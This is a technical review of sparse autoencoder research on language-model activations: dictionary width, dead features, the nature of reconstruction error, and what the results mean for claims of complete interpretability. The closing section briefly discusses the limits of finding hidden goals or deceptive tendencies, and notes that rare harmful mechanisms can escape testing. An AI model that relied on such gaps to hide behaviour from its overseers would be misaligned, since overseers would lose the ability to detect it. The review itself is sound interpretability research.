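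The body of the newer version still contains the stronger claim in places, but neither the Gemma SAEs nor those trained on the artificial manifolds can test it, because they all have finite width.

No independent group seems to have repeated the analysis. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites the finding that SAE reconstruction depends on curvature, but only as related work. The code and all the SAEs are public, so others could check the regressions without training anything new. Extending the regressions to another model family would require SAEs of at least two widths at every layer.

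## Low-rank activations and unused dictionary features

In Gemma 2, a wider dictionary helped least at layers with high intrinsic dimension. Low dimensionality can accompany a different kind of failure. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that when activations use fewer dimensions, more of an SAE's dictionary directions tend to be dead.

### The rank of attention outputs

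Wang and colleagues compared activations from a layer's attention output, its MLP output, and the residual stream after both. For each, they collected 10 million activations, dropped the few with extreme lengths, centred the rest and computed the effective rank from the singular values. In GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. One exception was Qwen3 8B on computer code, where the residual stream had an effective rank of 2,000, below the 2,410 of the attention outputs.

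Sixty percent can still be low because the singular-value formula gives minor dimensions a lot of weight. The table converts both figures to other measures, assuming an exact power law in 4,096 dimensions.

| Effective rank from singular values | Spectral exponent s | Effective rank from eigenvalues | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.25 | about 80 (2%) | about 13 |
| 90% | 0.71 | about 1,900 (46%) | about 430 |

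The first row probably exaggerates the concentration. In Llama's attention outputs, 75 percent of the singular values are above 1 percent of the largest, while the power law would put only 40 percent above that level.

In an attention block, an output matrix maps each head's result into the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found that this matrix shrinks some directions much more than others, which causes most of the steep drop at the end of the spectrum. They suggest that the heads write into overlapping subspaces, so their sum uses fewer dimensions than the heads have in total.

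They also tested how many dimensions the model's predictions depend on. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, they set one site's activations to zero, then restored the principal components in order of variance. Undoing 99 percent of the damage took 39 percent of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95 percent for MLP outputs and 97 percent for the residual stream. Zeroing the residual stream does more damage than zeroing one attention output, because it wipes out everything the model has computed so far. The remaining 1 percent is therefore presumably a larger loss for the residual stream, which makes the contrast stronger.

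### Directions that start in the wrong place

Wang and colleagues found that in Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, sites with lower effective rank had more dead features. Attention outputs at every layer and MLP outputs in the last two layers had the most, even though, by the measures described above, attention outputs should be easier to decompose than the residual stream.

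In their explanation, training begins with random directions spread evenly across all 4,096 dimensions. If most of the variance lies in a smaller "active" subspace, many of these directions lie mostly outside it and score low on every token. A direction that never ranks among the top k receives no gradient, so training doesn't move it.

In the extreme case where all the variance lies along a single line, each direction's score is its alignment with the line multiplied by the token's position on it. With k = 32, the same 32 directions score highest on every token on one side of the mean, and another 32 score highest on every token on the other side. In a dictionary of 16,384 directions, the remaining 16,320 are dead before training begins.

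As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose initializing the dictionary inside the active subspace. They project all the random dictionary directions onto the span of the activations' top 768 principal components and initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Training then proceeds as usual, and the directions can leave the subspace. The table shows the effect on SAEs with 32,768 directions and k = 50, trained on Llama's attention outputs.

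| Layer | Effective rank | Dead, ordinary start | Dead, subspace start | Error, ordinary start | Error, subspace start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 25,836 | 5,308 | 0.329 | 0.289 |
| 15 | 2,506 | 16,144 | 4 | 0.334 | 0.317 |
| 23 | 2,654 | 15,542 | 27 | 0.213 | 0.201 |

Starting in a random subspace made the results worse, so the benefit comes from choosing the right subspace. The method made little difference on the residual stream, which uses nearly all its dimensions.

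With a million features, 87 percent were dead after ordinary training, and subspace initialisation alone still left many dead. Wang and colleagues then also replaced the usual optimiser, Adam, with SparseAdam. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients for every parameter. If a feature has been inactive for a long time, this average is out of date and can cause an oversized update that makes the feature inactive again. SparseAdam updates only the parameters of active features. Together, the two changes reduced dead features to less than 1 percent.

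This failure therefore comes largely from training. Both kinds of SAE had the same number of directions, sparsity and reconstruction loss function, so ordinary training failed to find an available dictionary that had lower error and used almost every direction. The extra directions seem to be of normal quality. In a blind rating of 50 features from each kind of SAE, 31 from the subspace start and 30 from the ordinary start had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions.

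But dead features explain only a small part of the error. At layer 15, the remedy roughly doubled the number of live directions and lowered the error by 5 percent, to 0.317. A width exponent of 0.08 would predict about the same reduction. The number of dead features is also a poor guide to quality. At layer 7, the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead features left only 98 dead, far fewer than the subspace start did, but the error was higher (0.298).

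### Similar ranks, different outcomes

In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues call low rank a key cause of dead features, but elsewhere they say the causal mechanism is unresolved. Their appendix results for Llama 3.1 8B and SAEs with 16,384 directions show why some caution is needed.

| Site | Effective rank | Dead at k = 32 | Dead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 84.8% | 49.9% |
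| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 68.7% | 15.1% |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 58.5% | 21.9% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 27.0% | 0.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Effective rank separates attention outputs from the residual stream well. At all three layers, and at every width and sparsity tested, the attention output has more dead features than the residual stream. Within the residual stream, however, effective rank is a poor predictor of dead features. Layers 7 and 15 differ in effective rank by only 53 dimensions out of 4,096, yet at k = 32 one has 1.6 percent dead features and the other 27 percent. Layer 23 has a slightly lower effective rank than layer 7 but fewer dead features. Among the attention outputs, layers with lower effective rank have more dead features at k = 32, but this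 pattern does not hold at k = 128.

The correlation may therefore depend mostly on the contrast between two kinds of site, which differ in more than their rank. The share of dead features also depends heavily on k and the width of the SAE's dictionary, neither of which affects the spectrum of the activations. At layer 15 of the residual stream, doubling k to 64 lowers the share from 27 to 1.7 percent, while making the dictionary four times as wide at k = 32 raises it to 61 percent.

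The share of dead features differs even between two sets of runs in the same paper. For the layer 15 attention output with 32,768 directions, one set has 37 percent dead features at k = 60 and the other has 55 percent at k = 64, although a higher k should leave fewer. Other training details presumably account for the difference.

### An offset that kills features

Another possible cause is the mean of the activations. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split a direction's initial score into two parts:

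w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Here w is the encoder's direction and μ is the mean activation. The first term is the same for every token. If it is strongly negative, no token can make the score positive, so the direction is dead. If it is moderately positive, directions better aligned with the mean still score higher.

The share of dead directions depends on γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the overall standard deviation. With 100,000 test activations, Simon and colleagues' formula predicts that a fraction Φ(−4.26/γ) of the directions can never have a positive score, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At γ = 5, that is 20 percent. When only 64 of 8,192 directions can be active at once, the predicted share of dead directions rises to 94 percent. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, including vision and protein models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the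 share of directions that never score above zero and 0.89 with the share that are never active when the number of active directions is limited.

Subtracting the mean activation at the start removes this cause of dead features. In ESM3, a protein model, it cut dead features at initialisation from 83 percent to almost none. The dictionary can eventually learn the offset during training, but at high γ many features were still dead after two million steps.

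The subspace remedy could work partly by reducing the mean's effect on the scores. Wang and colleagues centred the activations to find the subspace, but their SAEs began training with offsets of zero. If part of the mean lies outside the leading components, projecting the directions onto those components removes that part's effect. Centring the attention outputs while keeping the ordinary random start would show how much of the benefit comes from removing the mean.

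Low rank can still produce dead features after the activations are centred. Simon and colleagues found many only where the effective rank, this time computed from eigenvalues, was below about 2 percent of the dimensions. The worst case was Evo1, a DNA model in which four of 4,096 components hold 99 percent of the variance. In Evo1, 73 percent of features were dead at initialisation and about 58 percent after training. Rescaling all the components to equal variance left no features dead at initialisation. The threshold isn't sharp, since one layer with an effective rank of 1.3 percent had few dead features and another at 1.4 percent had 21 percent. In the language models they tested, every layer had an effective rank of at least 20 percent, and centring alone was enough to avoid many dead features.

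Simon and colleagues describe their worst layers (effective ranks of 3 to 31) as far lower-rank than the attention outputs (1,000 to 2,400), but the two ranges come from different formulas. For a power-law spectrum, an effective rank of 60 percent by the singular-value formula is about 2 percent by the eigenvalue formula, so the attention outputs could be closer in rank to the worst layers than these figures suggest.

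### The spectrum of the dictionary itself

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) treated each dictionary direction of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B as a point, computed the variance spectrum of these points, and fitted a power law to the 100 largest eigenvalues. The exponent was 0.24 at layer 0, 0.47 at layer 12 and 0.25 at layer 24. The variance is therefore concentrated in the fewest dimensions at the middle layer, which Li and colleagues tentatively interpret as a bottleneck that compresses information.

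This matches only part of the pattern that Zaher and colleagues found in the same model. The width exponent is low in the middle layers, where the dictionary's spectrum is steepest, but it is also low in the final layers, where the spectrum is shallow again. Unlike the activations' spectrum, the dictionary's spectrum gives equal weight to a direction that is active on one token in a million and one that is always active. It also results from training the SAE, so it can't independently predict how well that training will go.

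The exponents may not be comparable between studies either. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the analysis on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B with three TopK SAEs of different widths. Their exponents ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all higher than Li and colleagues' value for the middle of the model. The exponents differ as much between the two studies as they do between layers in Li and colleagues' study.

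### Direct tests of linear dimensionality

A limited search of preprints found no study that relates the participation ratio or the spectral exponent to SAE error across a model's layers. The three attention outputs in the subspace experiment allow a crude comparison of error with effective rank. Layer 23 has the highest rank and the lowest error, but layer 15 has the middle rank and the highest error. These results show no consistent trend, and three layers would be too few to establish one.

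The closest work is by Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, who studied the first principal component in the middle layers of ten language models. Its share of the variance, w₁, ranged from 70 percent in Gemma 2 9B to 99.9 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. The participation ratio can't exceed 1/w₁², so it was at most about 2 in all ten. SAEs reconstruct this one component almost perfectly, which gives

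total error ≈ (1 − w₁) × error on everything else

In GPT-2, where w₁ is 0.97, an SAE that misses 14 percent of the variance outside the first component has a total error of only 0.4 percent. In Qwen2.5 7B, the total error is 0.04 percent, but the SAE misses 33 percent of the variance outside the first component, the most of any model measured. These real SAEs show the same false link between low dimensionality and low error as the 1,001-token example. Gemma Scope is largely free of the problem, since its errors with and without the first component differ by only a few percent.

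A dominant component also wastes active directions. On tokens with very large activations, SAEs on three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active directions to reconstruct it. Many combinations of directions add up to the same component and satisfy the TopK limit equally well, so each training run settles on a different set. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 directions whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no close match in a second run. As with dead features, a change to training fixed most of the problem. Adding a small penalty on the directions' total strength raised the share with a close match from 6 to 95 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or error.

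Delisle and Tan compared layers in only one model, Pythia 1.4B. The first component accounted for 93 to 94 percent of the variance at layers 3 and 12, where 14 and 8 percent of the top 50 directions, respectively, recurred between runs. At the last layer, it accounted for 11 percent of the variance, and 96 percent of the top directions recurred. By this measure, SAE decompositions were most consistent at the layer where variance was least concentrated.

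## What the unexplained part contains and whether it affects behaviour

A layer's reconstruction error doesn't show whether the SAE missed rare features or dense variation, or how much the model relies on what it missed.

### How much of the error a linear map predicts

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark tried to predict each SAE error vector from the activation with a linear map. If an SAE reproduces everything in one subspace and misses everything in a perpendicular one, the error is the activation's projection onto the second subspace, which a linear map can predict completely. If the SAE instead gets feature strengths wrong in a way that depends on which features are active, a linear map will predict little of the error.

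They used the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The maps predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error. The share was lower for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active directions.

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark call the rest nonlinear error. At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, this error stayed about constant as the dictionary widened at fixed sparsity. It fell slightly at layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, but those layers have too few SAEs for a firm conclusion. Llama Scope has only two widths per layer, so they did not study the effect of width there.

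The table breaks down the unexplained variance at layer 20 of the 9B model, using the curves that Engels, Riggs and Tegmark fitted to SAEs with about 60 active directions.

| Dictionary width | Total unexplained | Linear error that more width would remove | Linear error that would remain | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
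| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 18.6% | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

As the dictionary widens from 16,384 to about a million directions, the nonlinear part grows from 39 to 56 percent of the error. The last row assumes that both trends continue. Gemma Scope's wide SAEs also had less training relative to their size, which could make the total error level off too early.

The same tokens remain hard to reconstruct at every SAE width. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicts a larger SAE's error on that token well. The linear error also shrank with width on individual tokens, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed constant.

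### What each part could be

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark propose that the error has three sources: features the SAE has not learned, a dense component, and mistakes the SAE introduces when it estimates the features it has learned. They suggest that the first two make up most of the linear error and the third makes up most of the nonlinear error. If so, the three parts in the table correspond to unlearned features, dense structure and mistakes.

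One test of this idea uses the length of the error vector. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular features that have strengths 3 and 5 whenever they are present. Its dot product with the vector formed by adding 3 times the first direction to 5 times the second equals its squared length, which is 0, 9, 25 or 34 depending on which features are present. A linear function can therefore predict the squared length of a sparse sum well if the features are nearly perpendicular and have nearly constant strengths when present. Across all the SAEs, linear functions predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the squared length of the error. They did noticeably worse on the nonlinear part of the error than on the linear part, so the nonlinear part looks less like a sum of missing features.

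Engels, Riggs and Tegmark also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one SAE at layer 20. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its directions scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated measure of interpretability. It did worse on both measures, but the differences were small, and both parts were hard to decompose.

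The nonlinear part can't be read simply as the SAE's mistakes, because dense data produces it too. For example, an SAE might encode Gaussian data with equal variance in 1,000 dimensions, using a dictionary with a positive and a negative direction along every axis. If it keeps the 32 largest coordinates, about 80 percent of the variance is left unexplained. By symmetry, the best linear prediction of the error is 0.8 times the activation. This predicts 80 percent of the error's variance and leaves nonlinear error equal to 16 percent of the total variance. The SAE estimates all 32 strengths perfectly, but there is still nonlinear error because the choice of which 32 to keep depends on the activation.

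Curved features produce mostly nonlinear error. If eight directions cover a circle and one is active at a time, the error is 5 percent, and a linear map predicts only a twentieth of that error. On high-dimensional surfaces, extra width reduces such error very slowly, so nonlinear error that stays constant over a 64-fold increase in width could still come from curvature.

A weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark kept the dictionary fixed and used a search algorithm to choose better directions and strengths for each activation. This lowered the unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the nonlinear error. The remaining explanations are that the dictionary's directions don't match the model's features, or that about 60 linear directions are not enough to represent what the activation contains.

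Synthetic tests of the method gave mixed results. The researchers treated SAE reconstructions as if they were activations and added Gaussian noise to them. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise. When they added the noise to the SAE's output instead, their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the amount added. But the method failed on sums of random directions, so its accuracy depends on how the features are arranged, which nobody knows for a real model.

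### Features that are active on many tokens

SAEs do learn some dense structure. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active directions in several SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and the top two were the same in every SAE. One was active on about 40 percent of tokens and was stronger towards the end of a passage. The other was active on about 35 percent and was stronger towards the beginning. They also found pairs of opposite directions in which the less active one never seemed interpretable. They suspect a training failure, in which the less active direction merely cancels false activations of the other.

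Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, explain the pairs differently. Most SAEs allow only positive strengths, so a property that varies both ways along a line needs two opposite directions. They call a direction dense if it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Most dense directions had a nearly exact opposite, especially those active on more than 30 percent of tokens.

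One experiment tested whether SAE training creates dense directions. It used an SAE at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by that SAE's dense directions from the activations. A new SAE trained on the remaining activations learned almost no dense directions. When the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense directions was removed instead, dense directions appeared again. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense directions.

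The experiment shows that the activations themselves contain dense structure. It doesn't show that each dense direction corresponds to something the model uses as a unit, because an SAE could divide a dense subspace in several ways. Sun and colleagues found functions for some of the directions. At the last layer, removing one of them made the model more confident in its predictions, mainly by changing how the final normalisation step rescales the activation. Others raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a particular letter.

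In the middle layers, some pairs of directions seem to follow whichever topics a passage contrasts. In one text, the two directions in one pair matched casino facts and the search for a buyer, and in another they matched healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed activations along such directions and asked a language model which topic the continuation resembled. It answered "unclear" 2 to 5 percent of the time when the topics came from the same passage, and 53 to 80 percent of the time when they came from other passages. If this interpretation is right, these directions have a function but no fixed meaning, so a dictionary with one name per direction would misdescribe them.

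The number of dense directions rises sharply just before the output, and Zaher and colleagues found that reconstruction error in the same model also rises over the last few layers. Dense directions could contribute to that rise by taking up some of the 50 directions that can be active on each token. Twenty dense directions, each active on 30 percent of tokens, would take up an average of 6. Nobody seems to have tested whether this contributes to the error. Dense variation spread over hundreds of dimensions, as in Ma and colleagues' model, would instead stay in the error.

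### Errors that do more harm than noise

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested whether SAE errors change the model's predictions more than random errors of the same length. He used SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream, each with about 25,000 directions, which Bloom (2024) released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. For every activation, he compared the SAE's reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original. He measured this effect mainly by KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change.

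At every layer, the SAE's reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, so at some layers the SAE's errors were no worse than random ones. Gurnee expected a smaller effect there, because an attention output is only one layer's contribution.

When Gurnee replaced only a single token's activation, the SAE's reconstruction still did more than twice as much harm as the random point, so the gap doesn't come only from errors that add up over a passage. It also doesn't come from the reconstruction vectors being too short. The gap varied greatly from token to token. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as random points, and others were far worse. The size of the gap was unrelated to how common a token is, but tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers.

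Several replies argued that random noise is too weak a comparison. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a random error of length 1 typically changes the reading along any particular direction by only about 0.04, while an error of the same length caused by one missing feature changes that feature's reading by 1. If small changes have no effect on later layers, as one commenter suggested, the random error would have no effect but the missing feature would. Harmful errors would then be a sign that the SAE uses the right directions but gets some strengths wrong. Gurnee answered that, in that case, the SAE's errors should always be among the most harmful, which they are not.

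Later experiments supported the objection to the baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared SAE errors with random perturbations that match the covariance of real activations, and found that errors from ordinary SAEs had about the same effect as these perturbations. Much of the gap Gurnee found therefore comes from using a baseline with equal noise in all directions, which puts most of the noise's length into dimensions where activations hardly vary. The SAE errors still do as much harm as Gurnee measured, but the harm isn't specific to SAEs.

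Small changes to a real GPT-2 activation have little effect on the output until they reach a certain size. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that synthetic activations made by summing SAE directions lacked this plateau, even when some of their statistical and geometric properties matched those of real ones. A list of active directions may therefore leave out relations between them that affect the model's output.

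### Removing the error during a task

The average harm doesn't show what kind of information the error contains. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports preliminary results for one grammatical task on Gemma 2 2B. The model reads a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate" and has to prefer a plural verb, to agree with "girls". The researchers replaced the SAE errors at the last token with their dataset averages, at all but the final two layers.

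On a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with only average activations scores 0, removing the errors lowered performance to 0.13. Restoring the correct values of about 25 SAE features at layers 18 and 19 then raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. The errors at layers 11 to 18 mattered most, and removing only those left a score of about 0.3.

This suggests that the middle-layer errors contain information the model needs to compute features that SAEs find a few layers later. The researchers suggest that the model builds these features gradually, so no single layer's SAE detects the intermediate steps. The SAEs might also be missing ordinary features. Pure reconstructions may also be unusual inputs that later layers can't process properly, but this can't be the whole explanation. Inserting the errors from a sentence with a singular subject made the model favour the singular verb, so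 the errors must contain information about that sentence.

The study doesn't separate linear from nonlinear error. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark separated them for ordinary text at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, then added each part back to the reconstruction on its own. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. So even the part of the error that wider dictionaries fail to reduce affects the predictions.

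### Counting directions that affect the output

A wider dictionary could have more active directions without explaining much more of the model's behaviour. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tried to measure this difference. They define a layer's causal dimensionality as the effective rank of

Σ = average over texts of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activation. The eigenvalues of Σ are large for directions in which a small change strongly affects the output. Calculating Σ exactly would take too much computing power, so Sarkar and Deka counted SAE directions instead.

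They gave each direction a score that approximates how much its activity affects the next-token probabilities, averaged over 200 passages. They set a threshold so that 2 percent of the directions in the narrowest SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B passed it, then applied the same threshold to wider SAEs of matched sparsity.

| Dictionary width | Directions above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
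| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

From the narrowest SAE to the widest, the number of directions that fire on more than one token in 10,000 grew by a factor of 15.6, from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number with a measurable effect grew by a factor of only 4.35. Sarkar and Deka fitted the results for the four largest widths with a curve that levels off, and estimated a causal dimensionality of 1,990, or 86 percent of the model's 2,304 dimensions.

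This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 545 to 5,130, even though the quantity can't exceed 2,304 by definition. The counts also show no sign of levelling off, since the last doubling of the width raised the count by 87 percent. The growth figure depends on the starting point. From 65,536 directions, the count grew by a factor of 8.3 while the width grew by a factor of 16.

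Some of the other results hold by construction. Two percent of 16,384 is 328, so any SAE of that width has 328 directions above a threshold set at the top 2 percent. The paper presents the same count in Gemma 2 9B as evidence that causal dimensionality doesn't depend on model size, though it also states that the percentile fixes the number. The count is constant across eight layers for the same reason. The score needed to be in the top 2 percent does vary, and is 20 times lower at layer 23 than at layer 1.

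The result also depends on the threshold. At a tenth of the original threshold, the number of directions with an effect grew 21.4-fold, faster than the number of directions that fire, so the result failed a robustness criterion set in advance. With SAEs whose sparsity was not matched across widths, the count reached 28,801, an 88-fold increase.

Slow growth in the count could also come from splitting. Suppose one direction has an average effect of four times the threshold, and a wider SAE replaces it with eight directions, each active on an eighth of the same tokens. Each then has an average effect of half the threshold, so the count falls from one to zero even though the wider SAE explains the same behaviour. Sarkar and Deka suspect that splitting caused the dip at 65,536 directions, but it could lower the count at every width. In a test with planted directions, their method recovered none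 of the causal ones. The evidence suggests that the number of active directions overstates how much more of the model's behaviour a wider dictionary explains, but it is not enough to determine how many causal directions the layer has.

### Lower explained variance and better predictions

Much of an activation is information that earlier layers added to the residual stream. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (*ReSAE*, 2026) avoid training an SAE to relearn it at each layer. They choose several layers, fit a linear map with an offset from each to the next, and train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict. To reconstruct a later activation, they apply the map to the earlier reconstruction and add the SAE's output.

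In tests on Pythia-1.4B at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, with 40 to 320 active directions per layer, ReSAEs explained 78 to 86 percent of the variance, compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary SAEs. However, ReSAEs preserved next-token predictions better at every sparsity when each SAE received the original model's activation. With 320 active directions, the prediction loss with ReSAEs was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model.

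The comparison isn't quite equal because a ReSAE reconstruction at layer 18, the last of the four layers, builds on the active directions from all four, while an ordinary SAE has only those from its own layer. Replacing the residual stream at layer 18 also overwrites everything that came before, so when every SAE receives an original activation, the predictions should depend only on the layer 18 reconstruction. ReSAEs may do better partly because they have up to four times as many active directions at that layer. The paper gives one explained-variance figure per sparsity across all layers, so it is unclear whether ReSAEs also explain less variance at layer 18.

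In a harder test, each SAE received activations that earlier replacements had already changed. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better when very few directions were active, but ReSAEs did better with 160 per layer. At the same setting on Gemma 2 9B, ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, about half as much as ordinary SAEs (1.59 to 2.37). Even the smaller increase means the model predicts text much less well.

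A classifier using only five features was more accurate with ReSAE features than with ordinary SAE features, but ordinary SAEs were usually better for deleting a misleading association without damaging useful information.

Lee and Heimersheim describe a clearer case of the same divergence. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations generally have high reconstruction error but change the predictions little. Their errors are harmless up to a certain length, beyond which the harm rises steeply.

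### What reconstruction error leaves out

A standard approximation explains why the two measures can diverge. For a small error vector e, the change in the next-token probabilities is about

KL ≈ ½ Σ fᵢ eᵢ²

Here eᵢ is the part of the error along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions, and fᵢ is how sensitive the predictions are to changes along it. Reconstruction error is the sum of eᵢ² without the weights fᵢ. If one direction has a sensitivity of 10 and another 0.1, an error along the first does 100 times as much harm as an equally long error along the second.

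When only the dictionary's width changes, the proportions of the error in sensitive and insensitive directions probably stay similar, which would explain why Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error and damage to predictions fell together. The proportions and the sensitivities can both change between layers, models or training methods, so the same error can have very different effects. A small research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), describes such a case at the middle layer of increasingly large models. Explained variance at fixed sparsity could look better because the activations' variance had grown, even though the SAEs preserved the predictions less well.

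A very low reconstruction error limits the harm, since the model isn't infinitely sensitive to any direction. But a high error doesn't show how much function the SAE has lost. The relation between geometry and the width exponent in Gemma 2 therefore applies only to unexplained variance.

Like the other measure, average damage to predictions can miss a rare but important feature that the SAE fails to capture. If the feature occurs on one token in a million and its absence raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005.

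## What the evidence means for claims of complete interpretability

A claim that someone could explain a language model completely might mean any of four things:

- A dictionary reconstructs all the variance in the model's activations.
- Researchers have listed every feature the model represents and know what each one means.
- An explanation reproduces all of the model's behaviour.
- Researchers have found every mechanism that matters for safety, such as a hidden goal or a tendency to deceive.

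Scaling laws for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) directly address only how much variance SAEs explain. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how trained networks work, has no agreed standard for relating explained variance to whatever else complete interpretability requires. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field doesn't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

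### Why one kind of completeness does not give another

If an SAE reconstructed every activation at a layer exactly, it would explain all the variance and the model's output would not change, because the later layers would receive the same inputs as before. If any error remained, the output could change. Even an exact reconstruction would not explain the computation in the later layers.

Even with exact reconstruction, we wouldn't know what the features are. The four directions that reconstruct a circle exactly can be rotated to give another dictionary with zero error and the same sparsity, so there are infinitely many such dictionaries. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on a Stanford University website, makes the same point about SAEs in general and adds that real data are unlikely to meet the conditions for a unique solution.

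SAEs with different random starting points or widths find materially different features in the same activations. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, looked for something that the model itself determines. They treated the layers as steps in time and fitted a linear map that advances a set of measurements of the activation by one layer. The map's eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates, and Dhor and Chen proved that, under their assumptions, the error in estimating them shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples. However, the eigenvalues are not a list of concepts, and Dhor and Chen conclude that what can be identified is different from what people can read. The directions associated with the eigenvalues were also worse than principal components at predicting what happens when parts of the model are removed during a standard language task.

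A complete list of features might also be impossible to write down if each direction gets its own entry. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. The list could still be finite if each manifold were a single entry.

Even a finite list of features would take a long time to read. According to *DECODE* (2026), people can't inspect all the features of a typical SAE by hand, and automatically generated explanations can be unfaithful. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to get through a dictionary of 34 million directions at a single layer. The list would also leave out how the features interact. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that even perfect descriptions of the parts don't explain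 the whole if the account of how they fit together is wrong.

Reproducing a model's behaviour is not enough for complete interpretability, since an exact copy of the model reproduces all of its behaviour and explains nothing. It is also not enough for a circuit, a small set of components that carries out some task. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that a circuit that matches the model's behaviour is generally not the only one that does. Two such circuits could agree on every tested input and differ on an untested one. If a harmful mechanism responds to one token in a billion, a test on 10 million tokens has about a 99 percent chance of missing it.

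Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe (a small classifier trained on activations) supports only a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also distinguishes features that have a clear meaning from features that reflect how the model computes. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no general theorem yet shows that recovered features are a model's "unique and complete internal ontology".

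### What researchers have claimed and hoped

The hope of listing every feature goes back at least to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues wrote that the ability to enumerate all of a model's features would be a promising tool for showing that it will never deliberately deceive people. They presented this ability as a goal, not as something they had.

Two years later, Olah doubted that SAEs could find all of a model's features. In a note titled "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", he wrote that the 13 million features Anthropic had found in one of its Claude models seemed to be "only scratching the surface". The SAE had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least 100 times as many features. He thought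 that without significant breakthroughs, features rarer than some level might be effectively impossible to find.

An SAE with 1.3 billion directions (a hundred times 13 million) would have about 9 trillion parameters for Gemma 2 9B, roughly a thousand times as many as the model itself. Olah left open whether a much more efficient method could avoid this. He also noted that the rarest features matter less because they seldom occur, which is reasonable for average performance but not for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

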